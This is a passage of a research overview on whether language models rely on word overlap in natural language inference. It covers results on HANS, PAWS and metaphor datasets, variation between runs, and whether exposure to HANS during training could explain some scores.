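| Graphs only | 68 | 70 |

With the graphs added, GPT-4o answered "No" to 1,759 more HANS pairs and classified about 1,500 more pairs correctly, so roughly 1,600 of the additional rejections must have been correct. Without the graphs, GPT-4o must have wrongly accepted at least about a tenth of the 15,000 invalid hypotheses. On MNLI, most of the additional rejections were wrong. Min, Yang and Wein conclude that the graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and did not improve the model's grasp of meaning.

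Graphs did not help a fine-tuned BERT either. Over ten seeds, it averaged 52% on HANS with sentences only, 47% with sentences and graphs written out as text, and 51% with graphs only. These similar scores hide opposite biases. The graph-only models answered "entailment" for 98% of HANS pairs, and the models with both kinds of input for only 13%. (A passage in the paper's appendix has the graph-only models answering "non-entailment" 98% of the time, but the paper's own table and main text contradict it.)

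GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores do not establish how the frontier models of late 2026 perform on HANS. There is even less evidence on reasoning models. Honda and Oka's comparison includes only one, the small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which was also weak on ordinary SNLI pairs.

### Fine-tuning newer models on little data

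Fine-tuning can still produce a strong overlap bias in a model far larger than BERT. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a small part of MNLI. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama scored 92.0% on the matched MNLI pairs, 99.9% on the HANS entailment pairs and 39.2% on the HANS non-entailment pairs. Qwen scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1% on the same three sets.

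Llama 3.1 has about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base and much more pretraining, yet it accepted 61% of the invalid hypotheses. The smaller RoBERTa accepted 52% after training on all of MNLI. The size of the training set may explain part of the difference, since 10,000 random MNLI pairs would include only about seven exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic. The fine-tuning method may also matter, since Gao and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. However, Mosbach and colleagues found that LoRA gave OPT very similar results to training all the weights.

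Gao and colleagues then tried to supply the missing information in words. Their method shows each training pair to the model three times: alone, with a correct statement about how to do the task, and with a misleading one. The combined loss is

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the correct label in these three cases, and λ and γ are positive constants. Training therefore makes the correct label more likely after good advice and less likely after bad advice. At test time, the model receives no advice. Non-entailment accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, with almost no loss on the entailment pairs. Simply adding the correct advice to every training pair gave 42.3% and 43.4%.

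The fine-tuned models differ from the prompted ones in too many ways to conclude that fine-tuning caused the lower scores. A direct test would be to prompt the same Llama model with the HANS pairs before and after fine-tuning, and to report scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves separately.

### Overlap outside HANS

Progress on HANS has not carried over fully to PAWS, the set of question pairs that share words but often differ in meaning. In Bandel and colleagues' tests, the best model was the large version of ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. After six passes through the Quora training data, it correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases in PAWS but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases.

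GPT-3 scored 73.7% on PAWS with 16 examples and 80.5% with four. An earlier GPT-3 version with 175 billion weights scored 42.4%, about the same as BERT, so size alone does not explain the higher scores. Honda and Oka report 65.2% for GPT-4o with plain examples and 70.9% with all labels explained. If these scores are for the Quora part of PAWS, they are less impressive than they look, because Mosbach and colleagues calculate that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8% there.

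Overlap also seems to affect inference about figurative language. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral on sentence pairs containing metaphors. In most of the datasets, writers had made the hypothesis by replacing a few words of the premise, so the overlap was high. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally in different words, which should have helped if metaphor were the main difficulty.

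The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights fell from 95.0% to 87.6% on a dataset of rewritten sentences, but only from 90.5% to 88.6% on a dataset of naturally written pairs. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence large language models more than metaphor does. Some of the rewritten sentences may have changed in meaning while keeping their old labels, which would also lower accuracy.

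The internal vectors of newer models remain sensitive to shared words too. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. They turned each sentence into a single vector and counted a success if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

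Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed this test, even in their upper layers. Models trained to place similar meanings close together, including one based on Qwen3, were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but did poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The same models might still label HANS pairs correctly, because a model that processes both sentences together can compare them word by word. Rizwan and colleagues instead compared two vectors computed separately, much as a Siamese network does.

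### Variation between runs of larger models

It is uncertain whether larger models vary less between runs. With Bhargava and colleagues' own program, the standard deviation of overall HANS accuracy was 4 points for BERT-base, 2.4 for BERT-large, 1.7 for RoBERTa-base and 1 for RoBERTa-large, but the two large models had only three runs each. Rajaee and colleagues found the opposite order for the two base models, with deviations of 4.6 points for BERT and 7.8 for RoBERTa on the non-entailment pairs, also from three runs each.

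Mosbach and colleagues found large variation between runs in models with billions of weights. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the OPT model with 30 billion weights averaged 56.7% on the lexical overlap pairs over ten runs. The best run reached 72.3%, and only four generalized well. Fine-tuned models also varied widely. These results are not directly comparable to the variation McCoy and colleagues found across 100 BERT runs, because the seed here determined which 16 examples the model received, while the BERT runs all used the same training pairs.

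HANS accuracy could also change sharply within one fine-tuning run, as it did in some runs of the 13-billion-parameter OPT model after about 75 updates. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to track these changes, since accuracy on those pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. Developers can therefore use a small check during training to find a good stopping point, if they already know which shortcut to test for.

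Gao and colleagues used three seeds for Llama and Qwen but don't report how much the HANS scores varied between them. Their improvements of 8 and 5 points are hard to judge because differences of that size were common between BERT runs that differed only in their seed. None of these studies fine-tuned a model with billions of weights many times on all of MNLI and reported results for each construction separately, as the BERT experiment did.

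### Possible exposure to HANS

Exposure to HANS during training cannot explain BERT's scores, because Google released BERT before HANS existed. It probably doesn't explain RoBERTa's improvement either, since RoBERTa appeared in the same year as HANS. It could plausibly explain the scores of GPT-3 and later models, because the HANS files are public and include the labels, research papers quote its sentences, and other datasets reuse them. For example, *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) describes a dataset made by resampling HANS pairs so that each heuristic predicts a chosen label.

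GPT-3's results suggest that it had not memorised the whole test. A model that had should have done well on all three heuristics, but GPT-3 scored 96.9% on one group of non-entailment pairs and 42.2% on another. GPT-4o's errors are also evidence against complete memorisation. Partial exposure is harder to rule out, because a model could learn from a few published examples that pairs of sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors with swapped roles are usually labelled "non-entailment".

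Putting new words into the HANS templates would test whether a model had memorised the sentences, but not whether it was familiar with the constructions. A stronger test would use natural sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, written after the model's training data were collected, with equal numbers of valid and invalid hypotheses. If a model scored much lower on these pairs than on HANS, and people did not, exposure to HANS during training would become a more likely explanation for its HANS score.
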